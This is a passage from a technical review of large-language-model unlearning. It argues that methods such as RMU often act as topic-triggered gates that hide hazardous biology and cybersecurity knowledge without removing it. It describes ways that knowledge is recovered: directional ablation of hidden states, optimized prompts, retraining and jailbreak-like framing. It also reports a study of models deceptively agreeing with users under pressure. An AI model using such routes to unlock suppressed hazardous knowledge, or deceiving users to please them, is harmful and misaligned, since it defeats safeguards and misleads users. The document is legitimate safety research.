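If unlearning works like a backdoor attack, the retain loss can work as a defence. Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation (RNA), which adds a little random noise to the frozen original model's hidden states on retain examples and trains the new model to match the noisy states. This is meant to make the new model less sensitive to small displacements like those a forget word causes.

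Their theorem estimates the probability that this noise cancels the harm from a forget word:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise, and $r$ compares the sensitivity of the loss to the hidden state with and without the forget word. With $\eta = \nu$ and $r = 1$, the formula gives a probability of 0.35. The variances in the proof imply $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ rather than $1+r$, which lowers the probability to 0.30. Either way, more noise raises the probability, but never above one half. In the experiments, more noise helped at first and then hurt.

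The theorem has a more serious gap. It treats the finished model as if fresh noise still entered its hidden states when it answers a question, whereas the method adds noise only during training. For RMU, whose retain loss is a squared distance, a short calculation shows how little the noise changes on average. If $\delta$ is the noise, with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| h_\theta - (h_{ref} + \delta) \big\|^2 = \big\| h_\theta - h_{ref} \big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

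The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so the average gradient is the same as without noise. Any benefit for RMU has to come from the randomness of individual training steps, which the theorem doesn't describe. The calculation doesn't apply to the methods that work on output probabilities, because in those methods the noise passes through the later layers before the comparison.

RNA raised the accuracy of all nine versions on the "SARS-CoV-2" questions by 3 to 31 points, and WMDP accuracy rose by at most 3.3 points. The researchers chose the best noise level for each method, which makes the results look somewhat better. For RMU, the gain did not carry over to the phrases from the forget documents, where accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with RNA.

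Dang and colleagues say that RNA blurs the boundary around the forget words, so that one such word no longer reliably sets off the trigger. They say it doesn't erase anything. Models trained with RNA even regained the forgotten knowledge faster when the researchers fine-tuned them on material from the forget set. A method can therefore reduce false alarms without bringing the model any closer to removing the knowledge.

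### A hazardous question before a harmless one

A whole question about the forget topic is a much stronger cue than one term. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) proposed SEPS, a measure of separability that uses prompts combining a harmless question with material from the forgotten domain. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted this design in *RA²*, placing a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the MMLU question. In one of their prompts, the harmless question is an abstract algebra problem, unrelated to biology or computer security.

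They also repeated the test with an inserted forget term. The table gives their results for Zephyr. RMU-LAT combines RMU with adversarial training, and RA² (retain-anchored attraction) is the method they propose.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU (%) | With a forget term (%) | After a WMDP question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 |
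| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 |

Putting a WMDP question in front lowered the accuracy of the original model, which serves as the control, by 2.2 points, so the prefix is only a mild distraction in itself. The same prefix lowered RMU's accuracy by 27 points, leaving it close to chance. This low score was consistent across random seeds. Over ten runs, RMU averaged 29.5% on these prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

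The prefix may do more damage than the inserted term because it contains more words from the topic and because it comes first. The model processes text from left to right, so a hazardous question at the start can affect the hidden states of everything that follows, while a virus name among the answer options can't affect those of the question above it. The experiments don't separate the effect of position from that of the number of topic words.

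In a free-text example from Ling and colleagues, the RMU model answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green. When they added a note that the prompt appeared in a biosecurity risk review and that no operational instructions were needed, the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", while RA² still answered "chlorophyll". With the same note in front of a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, the RMU model began a sentence about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

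Outright gibberish seems to be rare. On 500 of the mixed prompts, an automatic check flagged none of RMU's written answers as empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. But they were further from the correct answers than the original model's were, scoring 18.1 rather than 27.9 for word overlap with the correct text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes another benchmark, BLUR, which joins forget questions to unrelated retain questions and inserts forget-related terms into others. Ling and colleagues ran the combined questions and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question alone remained in each model's answer. The original model scored only 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, since it had two questions to answer. Models unlearned with RMU and GradDiff scored 0.129 and 0.021. Unlearning doesn't explain the whole loss, because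 the original model's score was also low.

Ling and colleagues also reversed the order, putting a harmless MMLU question before a WMDP question. RMU scored 27.3% on WMDP biology questions asked directly and 27.7% after the harmless prefix, while the original model scored 63.7% and 62.3%. So the harmless prefix did not help the unlearned model answer the hazardous questions. This counts against a gate that responds only to how a prompt begins, or one that harmless text easily dilutes. But a model that had lost the knowledge would give the same result, so the reverse test can't distinguish suppression from removal.

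### How RA² redirects forget states

Ordinary text doesn't produce hidden states near RMU's random target, so the later layers never learned to process such states. RA² instead moves the hidden states of forget text toward those of ordinary text.

Training begins by recording the hidden states of tokens in the retain set at one layer, the seventh in Zephyr. From these, RA² selects 5,000 widely spaced states as anchors. For every token of forget text it then finds the three anchors that are closest in direction and gives the nearer ones more weight. The forget loss is

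$$\mathcal{L}_{attr} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_{j} a_j \big(1 - \cos(h, r_j)\big)\right]$$

where $h$ is the hidden state of the forget token, $r_j$ is an anchor and $a_j$ is its weight. The loss is lowest when $h$ points the same way as its anchors. A separate retain loss keeps the hidden states of retain text close to the original at the next layer up. The anchors are only needed during training.

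These two losses still reward a change that affects forget text and spares retain text, so RA² can produce a gate just as RMU can. RA² differs from RMU in how it blocks. If the gate mistakenly triggers on a harmless question and moves the question's hidden states to a region that ordinary text also occupies, the later layers are more likely to produce a sensible answer.

To test whether the direction matters, Ling and colleagues rotated the target in steps from straight toward the anchors (0°) to straight away from them (180°). MMLU accuracy stayed at about 57% at every step, and average WMDP accuracy stayed between 27% and 31%. These usual scores don't measure whether a passing mention of the topic disables the model, which did depend on the direction. Accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 44.6% at 0° to 24.0% at 90°, and accuracy with an inserted term fell from 57.2% at 0° to 24.9% at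 180°.

RA² reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Its accuracy still fell 13.6 points after a WMDP question, compared with 2.2 for the original model. Part of its lead over RMU may come from forgetting slightly less. When Ling and colleagues strengthened the attraction by a third, average WMDP accuracy fell to 28.1%, close to RMU's 27.6%, and accuracy after a WMDP question fell to 32.6%, only about three points better than RMU.

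A method's settings seem to matter as much as the choice of method. In one comparison by Ling and colleagues, NPO scored 54.2% on ordinary MMLU, 54.5% with an inserted term and 45.3% after a WMDP question, with WMDP accuracy down to 29.9%. Dang and colleagues' two NPO versions did far worse with an inserted term, at 29.4% and 43.2%, after a similar amount of forgetting. Changing the amount of retain text also changed RA²'s score on the mixed prompts by up to ten points. So although large false-alarm rates are common among these models, they aren't an inevitable result of forgetting.

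### Damage to nearby knowledge as a rival explanation

A model can fail harmless questions near the forget topic even without a gate. Unlearning may have damaged the knowledge around its target, which could explain the drops in virology and computer security scores that Li and colleagues saw. If an unlearned model fails a question about vaccines, we can't tell whether it has lost the answer or blocked it.

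Matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions of a question require the same knowledge. The RMU model that names chlorophyll when asked the plain question hasn't lost that fact. Lost knowledge of biology also can't explain why a WMDP question disrupts an algebra problem. Similar reasoning applies to Peleg and colleagues' question about the letters in "Challenger", since spelling the word doesn't require knowing about the shuttle.

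Another possible explanation is that unlearning makes models easier to distract, so that any unexpected text would lower their scores. Testing this requires comparing two cues on the same unlearned model. The mixed prompts don't allow that comparison, because their control is the original model after a WMDP question, not the RMU model after a harmless one. Ling and colleagues make the comparison in another test, where they put either "Context label: general biology" or "Context label: biosecurity risk" above the same MMLU questions, one of which is about accounting for inventory.

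For each label, they measured how far unlearning had moved the model's scores for options A, B, C and D from the original model's. They first subtracted the average of the four scores from each, so that only the differences between options counted. RMU's scores had moved 1.44 units further under the biosecurity label than under the harmless one, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over ten runs. For RA², the gap was 0.60. If every label affected the scores equally, the gap would be close to zero.

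The effect on accuracy was small. Under the biosecurity label, the RMU model scored 50.0% and the original model 53.1%. The single-run scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 questions, so the difference is about two answers. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, RMU's accuracy under the same label was 43.8%, against 64.1% for the original. But RMU had lowered that model's ordinary MMLU score from 72.9% to 57.3%, so general damage probably explains much of the loss. The shift in option scores is better evidence, and it shows that the model responds to the topic of the label.

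Another check is to compare unlearned models with a model that never learned the topic, which should still answer harmless questions that mention it. Ling and colleagues used a pair of models from the Deep Ignorance project, one of which was trained without hazardous biology texts. On 3,000 mixed prompts, RA² came closer to the pair's answer patterns than the other unlearning methods did. They judged closeness from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that can distort distances, so the ranking is only suggestive.

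The matched pairs make it more likely that the model fails these harmless questions because it blocks by topic than because it lost the knowledge to answer them. They don't show whether the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, because none of the questions test it. A model could lose everything it knew about dangerous viruses and still produce nonsense whenever a prompt mentions one.

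## What topic-triggered blocking looks like inside the model

Researchers test whether hazardous knowledge is still in an unlearned model's weights by comparing its hidden states with the original model's, altering some of them, and checking whether the right answers return.

Detecting the topic with a probe is weak evidence of topic-triggered blocking, since any competent model represents what a text is about. Interventions can provide stronger evidence. Cancelling a block should restore whatever knowledge it hides. If the topic signal triggers the block, erasing only that signal should prevent the block.

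duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, an online note based on an undergraduate thesis, ran into the limits of probes with an RMU version of the small model Gemma-2-2B. The author trained probes to predict whether the model's reply would be nonsense, using 1,000 WMDP questions and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The best one, at layer 12, scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But RMU is meant to produce nonsense on WMDP questions and not on ordinary ones, so a probe that had only learned to spot biology and computer security could also score well. The author concluded that such a probe finds a correlate of unlearning, which may not be the mechanism.

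### A large vector at layer 8

In a short, informal study in 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran hazardous prompts through Zephyr-7B and its RMU version and compared the hidden states at the last token. The states were similar through the early layers, then diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, where RMU's forget loss acts. The RMU model's hidden states also became much larger in norm there, as they would if the model had added a large vector to them.

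To estimate that vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states over many hazardous prompts in each model and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction $\hat{u}$. They then ran the RMU model again while replacing each hidden state $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

This operation, called directional ablation, deletes the part of the state that lies along $\hat{u}$. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $(3, 4)$, and RMU adds 20 to the first. Ablating the first direction turns $(23, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. This removes the original 3 along with the disruptive 20, but losing the 3 should matter little in a real model with thousands of coordinates. Arditi and colleagues found one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and ablated both at once.

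After the ablation, the RMU model mostly stopped producing nonsense. On WMDP, the ablation closed about 71% of the accuracy gap between that model and the original in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Ling and colleagues report that unlearning lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 27.3%. With scores like these, closing 71% of the gap would bring accuracy back to about 53%. The researchers did no further training and added no text to the prompts, so much of the knowledge behind the biology answers must have survived unlearning.

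Deleting $\hat{u}$ restored only part of the original score. If RMU had only added a multiple of $\hat{u}$ to each state, deleting that direction would have restored nearly the original state and score. So RMU must have changed something else, especially in cybersecurity. The written answers also suggest this. On one biology question, the original model gave a specific fact, and the ablated model replied in fluent English that no such fact was known.

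Arditi and colleagues called the part that this ablation reversed "shallow" and the rest "deep." The answers that stayed missing may be gone from the weights, or a second block may hide them in directions that the researchers didn't delete.

### Neurons that already respond to the topic

Each layer of a language model contains neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which hidden states make it fire, and its output weights determine the vector it then adds to the hidden state. The standard RMU code trains only the output weights, so it can change what a neuron adds when it fires but can't directly make it fire on a new subject.

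This led Arditi and colleagues to suggest that RMU takes neurons that already fire on hazardous text and redirects their output toward the disruptive vector. The result would be the least-squares classifier from the theory, with neurons as its features and the most weight on those that fire on forget text but not on retain text. This would also explain part of the shortfall after ablation, because a neuron that used to help with biology questions would now write the disruptive vector instead, and deleting the vector wouldn't restore the neuron's original output. The researchers' preliminary check of this idea was inconclusive.

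The Gemma note offers more evidence for topic-triggered blocking, although it is one student's work on one small model and hasn't been peer reviewed. Ablating a single direction closed 74.2% of the gap in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. As a control, ablating a random direction at right angles to the first recovered almost nothing, so the recovery depends on which direction is ablated.

The author averaged two directions to get that one, the first extracted from biology questions and the second from cybersecurity questions. The two were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and the author took this as a sign that both topics share one mechanism. But the loss in the note has a single random target for all forget text. If training used the same target for both topics, that alone would align their directions.

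To find out what produces the direction, the author used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features that people can often name. In the original model, the features most closely tied to the direction were generic, such as statistical terms and memory management in C++. In the RMU model, they included words about infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. We would expect this if RMU had attached the disruptive vector to features that already represented the topic.

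To test the trigger, one would still have to switch off the disease features in an intact RMU model and see whether the nonsense stops. The author removed one feature, for medical conditions and healthcare, but only after ablating the direction, when little of the block remained. Accuracy then rose by 1.1 points in biology, 1.6 in cybersecurity and 0.7 on MMLU. Gains on all three don't suggest that the feature was holding back biology in particular.

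### Comparison with refusal training

Developers deliberately build a gate into chat models through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. These two groups of requests are much like a forget set and a retain set. On a common account, the model forms an internal signal that a request is harmful, and this signal triggers the refusal. The model still has the knowledge it declines to share. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to keep the signal weak so that the model answers.

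In practice, RMU's block is similar enough to refusal that nearly the same method can find the direction behind each. Arditi and colleagues developed the method for refusals, and the Gemma study applied it to RMU after replacing the score for refusing with a score for nonsense.

A jailbreak keeps the gate from firing, though, while a directional ablation lets the gate fire and cancels the block. The ablation can therefore reveal hidden knowledge without identifying the trigger. In the office example, a jailbreak is like asking about the deal without using the code name, and an ablation is like overruling the receptionist after she has heard it.

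RMU also does more damage than a refusal. A refusing model still processes the request and writes a coherent reply, while RMU corrupts the hidden states that later layers need for any answer, including an answer to a harmless question in the same prompt. The two gates also have different triggers. Refusal training targets harmful intent, so a well-trained model should still explain to a student how vaccines work. Training a gate on biosecurity papers and general text does not push it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

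### A trigger that the model still detects

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied deception triggered by pressure to agree with the user. They told two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to keep the user happy by agreeing, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models often agreed even when they answered the same question correctly when asked neutrally. Tang and Khanna then trained the models to respond under pressure as they did without it. On new questions, the rate of judged deception fell from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for R1.

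They then compared hidden states at every eighth layer. A probe still distinguished pressuring prompts from neutral ones with 93–99% accuracy, compared with 99% in the original models. At layer 8, the direction separating the two kinds of prompt had barely turned. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1. But at layer 56, near the end of the network, the average position of pressuring prompts along the original direction changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1.

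Tang and Khanna infer that the models still detect the pressure and that training added a late push in the opposite direction, which they think explains why the change was so easy to undo. Ten training examples raised the rate of wrong agreement from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in R1. The same ten examples made the original models give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because those were probably the questions where the original models were hardest to sway. The researchers didn't cancel the shift at layer 56 to see whether the deception returned, so they have shown only a correlation between the shift and the behaviour.

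The probe results provide little evidence about retain losses, because they come from a method that has no retain loss and trains only on pressuring prompts. Tang and Khanna's full method, PACT, adds ordinary training on the original model's responses to harmless system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), but they report no probe results for it.

This case suggests that fine-tuning can leave detection intact and change how the model responds, which is also how a topic gate would work. The comparison is only partial, because Tang and Khanna wanted the models to lose a habit and keep their knowledge, while most unlearning aims to remove knowledge.

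The retain loss largely confined the change to pressuring prompts, as the theory predicts. Without it, the training also disrupted harmless uses of the system prompt. Before training, QwQ kept 27 of 30 secrets that its instructions told it to keep, such as plans for a surprise party, and R1 kept 28. After training without the retain loss, each kept two. With the same forget training plus a retain loss, QwQ kept 26 and R1 kept 24. Nobody has measured how the retain loss affected the late shift.

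### Stored facts and what suppresses them

RMU works on hidden states by design, so a vector there is expected. Methods that work on output probabilities could behave differently. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested two of these methods, GradDiff and DPO, on LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They had each model unlearn ten well-known concepts similar to Harry Potter.

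They describe the output $M$ of a layer's neurons as

$$M = m\,W_V$$

where each row of $W_V$ is a value vector, the vector that one neuron adds when it fires, and $m$ lists the coefficients, which say how strongly each neuron fires. Earlier research suggests that the value vectors store much of a model's factual knowledge. If a value vector adds 2 to the score of the right answer for each unit of its coefficient, a coefficient of 3 adds 6. Setting the coefficient to zero makes the contribution disappear without changing the stored vector.

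Hong and colleagues restored one component at a time from the original model, usually in five neighbouring layers at once. They measured how far this returned the model's next-token scores to the original ones, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

| Restored component | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle layers onward | above 0.3 |
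| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or above |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

The first row doesn't prove that the value vectors survived unlearning. If the coefficients stay near zero, restoring the vectors they multiply has almost no effect, whether or not training damaged those vectors. The third row is better evidence, because the restored coefficients worked with the unlearned model's own value vectors. But those coefficients came from the original model as it processed the same text, and its output is largely fixed by the time it reaches the last layers. Some of the recovery may therefore be an answer carried over from the original model.

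These blocks also affected answers outside their topics. Hong and colleagues tracked four methods during training, and as the answers about the target concept moved away from the original wording, so did the answers to unrelated questions. A change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a loss of knowledge, but a block that affected only its topic would have left the unrelated answers unchanged. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much each input token influences the output before and after unlearning, and describes a related trade-off in which current methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or damage general performance.

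Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression in individual neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activity by the gradient of the forgotten answer's probability with respect to that activity. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Removing the knowledge should reduce the positive influence, while suppressing it should add negative influence.

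Yang and colleagues applied this measure to facts about celebrities in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Across gradient ascent, GradDiff, DPO, NPO and RMU, negative influence generally grew by more than positive influence fell. They call the neurons responsible for this "spurious unlearning neurons". The result is unlikely to be an artefact of the measure, because the gradient of a probability is proportional to the probability, so both kinds of influence should tend to shrink as an answer becomes unlikely.

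Gradient ascent produces suppression without a retain loss, so a retain loss isn't necessary for it. But a retain loss does seem to limit where suppression acts. In the Llama model, accuracy on the facts to be retained was 89.2% before unlearning. It fell to 58.4% after gradient ascent, but only to 81.0% after GradDiff, which adds a retain loss to the same forget loss.

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent suppression. Their method, SSIUU, is GradDiff with an added penalty on growth in negative influence. To test it, they retrained each unlearned model on either a tenth of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated instructions, then measured its accuracy on forgotten facts that weren't in the retraining data. All the models had scored 0% before retraining.

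| Method | Llama, after forget examples (%) | Llama, after unrelated text (%) | Qwen, after forget examples (%) | Qwen, after unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| GradDiff | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

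The penalty greatly reduced the recovery seen with plain GradDiff, which supports the claim that suppressing neurons had been hiding the facts. Its advantage over the other methods was less consistent. On Llama, RMU and DPO did nearly as well after unrelated text, and NPO was close on both tests.

A fact can also stay hidden without any neuron suppressing it. A language model's last linear layer turns the final hidden state into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so information stored along a direction can't affect the output if moving the hidden state along that direction changes all the scores equally.

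Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far a direction is from raising all scores equally. Under their assumptions about noise, the information that leaks into the output is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 \,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average position along that direction for each possible answer $S$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero nothing leaks, and yet the hidden state can contain as much information about the answer as before. The theorem shows that output and hidden states can come apart, but it doesn't establish that unlearning makes them do so.

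Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for leftover information by attaching a small trained decoder to each layer to write out answers from the hidden states. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. They found substantial leftover information across three benchmarks. The decoders also recovered information from models unlearned with RMU, which had looked robust under the usual multiple-choice probes.

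### Tests that may teach the answer

The researchers trained those decoders on part of the forget set. This is a concern because many tests for leftover knowledge may themselves add that knowledge to the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute.

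Researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about the authors in the test. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. So when an unlearned model improves after retraining, some of the improvement may come from learning such patterns rather than recovering old knowledge.

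This weakens the evidence from the retraining results but doesn't explain all of them. The SSIUU and GradDiff models went through the same kind of retraining, but the Llama versions reached 14.8% with SSIUU and 48.1% with GradDiff. If the retraining data had taught the answers, both models should have learned them, unless the penalty also makes a model harder to retrain.

Feng and colleagues make a similar case against optimized prompts, which a program finds by searching for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In one earlier study, a 100-token string raised accuracy to about 55% on roughly 1,300 biology questions. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about $1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430$ bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle encode those answers.

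However, the string's capacity alone isn't evidence that it contains the answers, especially since the search used fewer than ten questions. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorized them. They then used seven questions to search for a string on that model, and gave the string to the ordinary version, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string injected knowledge, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the string instead helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had.

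The researchers also object to how the answers are scored. With one optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked its written answers. Such a string can restore the ability to pick the right letter without restoring the ability to state the fact.

The first objection has little force against directional ablation, which applies the same deletion to every question. A single direction, averaged over many prompts, can't specify which of four letters is correct for each of more than a thousand questions, and in the Gemma study deleting a random direction didn't help. The second objection does apply, because the figures of 71% and 45% come from multiple-choice scores. The ablated model also fluently denied a fact that the original had stated, so ablation may recover less in written answers. Neither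 objection affects the evidence from false alarms, which doesn't depend on recovering forgotten knowledge.

Copying activations from the original model, as Hong and colleagues did, is more open to error, because those activations may themselves carry the answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* reverses the direction. It first copies hidden states from a reference model, which was never trained on the forget data, into the original model and measures how much the original's predictions of the forgotten answer worsen. It then does the same with states from the unlearned model and scores this second drop relative to the first. If the unlearned model's states still contain the knowledge, the second drop should be small. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent from the unlearned model's states as from the reference model's.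 The comparison corrects for whatever the original model can supply by itself, but it requires a reference model, which rarely exists for real-world knowledge.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs neither a reference model nor any training. They take the model's hidden state for a question that names a subject, subtract its hidden state for the same question with the name removed, and repeat this for many questions on the same subject. In ten language models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter, which the models knew, and scattered for TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning, the amount of scatter correlated with how easily attacks brought the knowledge back, at about −0.5 when the attack put examples in the prompt. But the sign of the correlation depended on the type of attack, so scatter alone doesn't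 show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed.

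## Unlearning built openly as a classifier and a block

The theory predicts that an unmodified model with a classifier and a block attached can match the scores of unlearning methods. Several groups have built such systems, some as practical methods and some to test the benchmarks.

### Embedding-corrupted prompts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, leave every weight of the language model as it was. Their system, ECO, passes each prompt $x$ to a much smaller model, which estimates the probability $p(x)$ that the prompt concerns the forget topic. Below a threshold $\tau$, the prompt goes to the main model unchanged. Otherwise, ECO corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the entrance to the model. With $e$ for the embeddings and $\tilde{e}$ for the corrupted ones, the whole system is

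$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_0(e) & \text{if } p(x) < \tau \\ f_0(\tilde{e}) & \text{if } p(x) \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

This is the gated model from the theory. It blocks a question by garbling it and returning the original model's answer to the garbled version. A fixed refusal would be simpler, but a model retrained without the forgotten data would guess rather than refuse, and the original model does much the same when the question is garbled.

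In the WMDP tests, the corruption is random noise in one coordinate of each token's vector. To set its strength $s$, Liu and colleagues need a target score, and for WMDP the natural one is 25%. They run the model with slightly more and slightly less noise and move $s$ toward whichever brings the score closer to the target:

$$s_{new} = s - \eta\,\frac{d(s+\mu) - d(s-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the target, $\mu$ is the small change in strength and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $s$ is 5, and accuracy is 41% at strength 4.9 and 40% at strength 5.1. The distances are 16 and 15, the fraction is $(15-16)/0.2 = -5$, and a step size of 0.1 raises $s$ to 5.5.

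The table compares ECO on Zephyr with three methods that change the weights. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
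| RMU | 29.7 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

ECO has the best score in every column, although all the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. The same noise strength also worked on much larger models. On DeepSeek-V2-Chat, with 236 billion parameters, biology accuracy fell from 76.5% to 23.2% and MMLU accuracy stayed at 74.7%. So good WMDP and MMLU scores can't show that a method has removed any knowledge.

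We can also work out what kind of gate would produce RMU's scores. Suppose a gate misses a fraction $m$ of the biology questions and gives false alarms on a fraction $a$ of the MMLU questions, and the model guesses whenever the gate fires. If the errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions, the expected scores are

$$64.2\,m + 25\,(1-m) \quad\text{and}\quad 58.9\,(1-a) + 25\,a$$

Setting these equal to 29.7 and 57.5 gives $m = 0.12$ and $a = 0.04$. A gate that misses one biology question in eight and wrongly blocks one MMLU question in 25 would get the same two scores as RMU.

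ECO shows that such a gate is enough to do well on the benchmarks, but this doesn't mean that RMU contains one. Only other evidence, such as the experiments on hidden states, can show whether fine-tuning learns a gate.

TOFU's stricter test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors. It measures the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to right ones, and gives a p-value close to 1 when the two models are statistically indistinguishable. For Llama-2-7B, a version of ECO that sets embedding coordinates to zero scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.99 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, while the original model never scored above 0.003. Random noise at a fixed strength scored only 0.04 and 0.008 on the two larger tasks, so the match depends on the choice of block. The classifier's task was also easy, because it had trained on the same forget questions that the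 test used. But a comparison of outputs alone can't rule out a gate, even when the reference is a retrained model.

### A shortcut in the topic line

ECO's unchanged MMLU scores were partly an artifact of the prompt format. The prompts for both WMDP and MMLU begin with a line that names the subject of the question. Another research group found that ECO's first classifiers sorted prompts by this line alone. The subject label was the same kind of shortcut as the code name in the Mercury example.

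Liu and colleagues removed the line from the training examples, added 3,000 synthetic questions and trained a new classifier. They made a similar correction for a harder test, in which the model had to forget law, economics and physics but keep closely related subjects. In that test, the revised law classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions. If the model guesses on those eight, its accuracy in jurisprudence should fall by about 3.6 points. Yet the paper reports 74.1% both with and without ECO, so the score with ECO may date from before the correction.

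Despite this problem, the classifier still does better than RMU on both biology and MMLU. For one version of the WMDP classifier, the paper lists a miss rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 1% on general benchmarks. With those rates, the formulas above give about 26.6% on biology and 58.6% on MMLU. In the jurisprudence test, RMU's accuracy fell to 37.0%.

### Filters and switched modules

The group that found the shortcut had already tested even simpler gates in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024). One gate blocked any answer from a TOFU-trained model that contained a forgotten author's name. On the 10% task, this keyword search blocked 92% of the answers about forgotten authors and none of the correct answers about the others. It works because almost every TOFU question names exactly one author. A linear classifier trained on top of a frozen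 Llama-2-7B blocked 97% of the answers about forgotten authors and kept 93% of those about the others. Asking the same model whether an answer mentioned any of the listed authors blocked 92.5% but kept only 21.2%.

Filtering answers doesn't work for WMDP because each answer is a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They prompted Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question involved biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it classified a question as unsuitable, they prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

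This filter lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, about as much as SSD did but much less than RMU, which lowered it to 31.2%. The filter left the MMLU score far higher than SSD did (56.6% against 40.7%). It also did less damage than RMU to related knowledge. Virology accuracy fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter and to 25.9% with RMU.

An instruction to forget a topic can badly hurt a model's general performance if no gate limits it to prompts about that topic. When Thaker and colleagues put a request to forget Harry Potter in front of every prompt, Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. They argue that the field needs metrics that can distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning.

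A block can also sit inside the network. Ren and colleagues describe methods that freeze the original weights and attach a plug-in module that changes the hidden states. In a detector-switched design, the module is active only when a detector finds the forget topic. If the module would add $\delta(h)$ to a hidden state $h$, the new state is

$$h + g(x)\,\delta(h)$$

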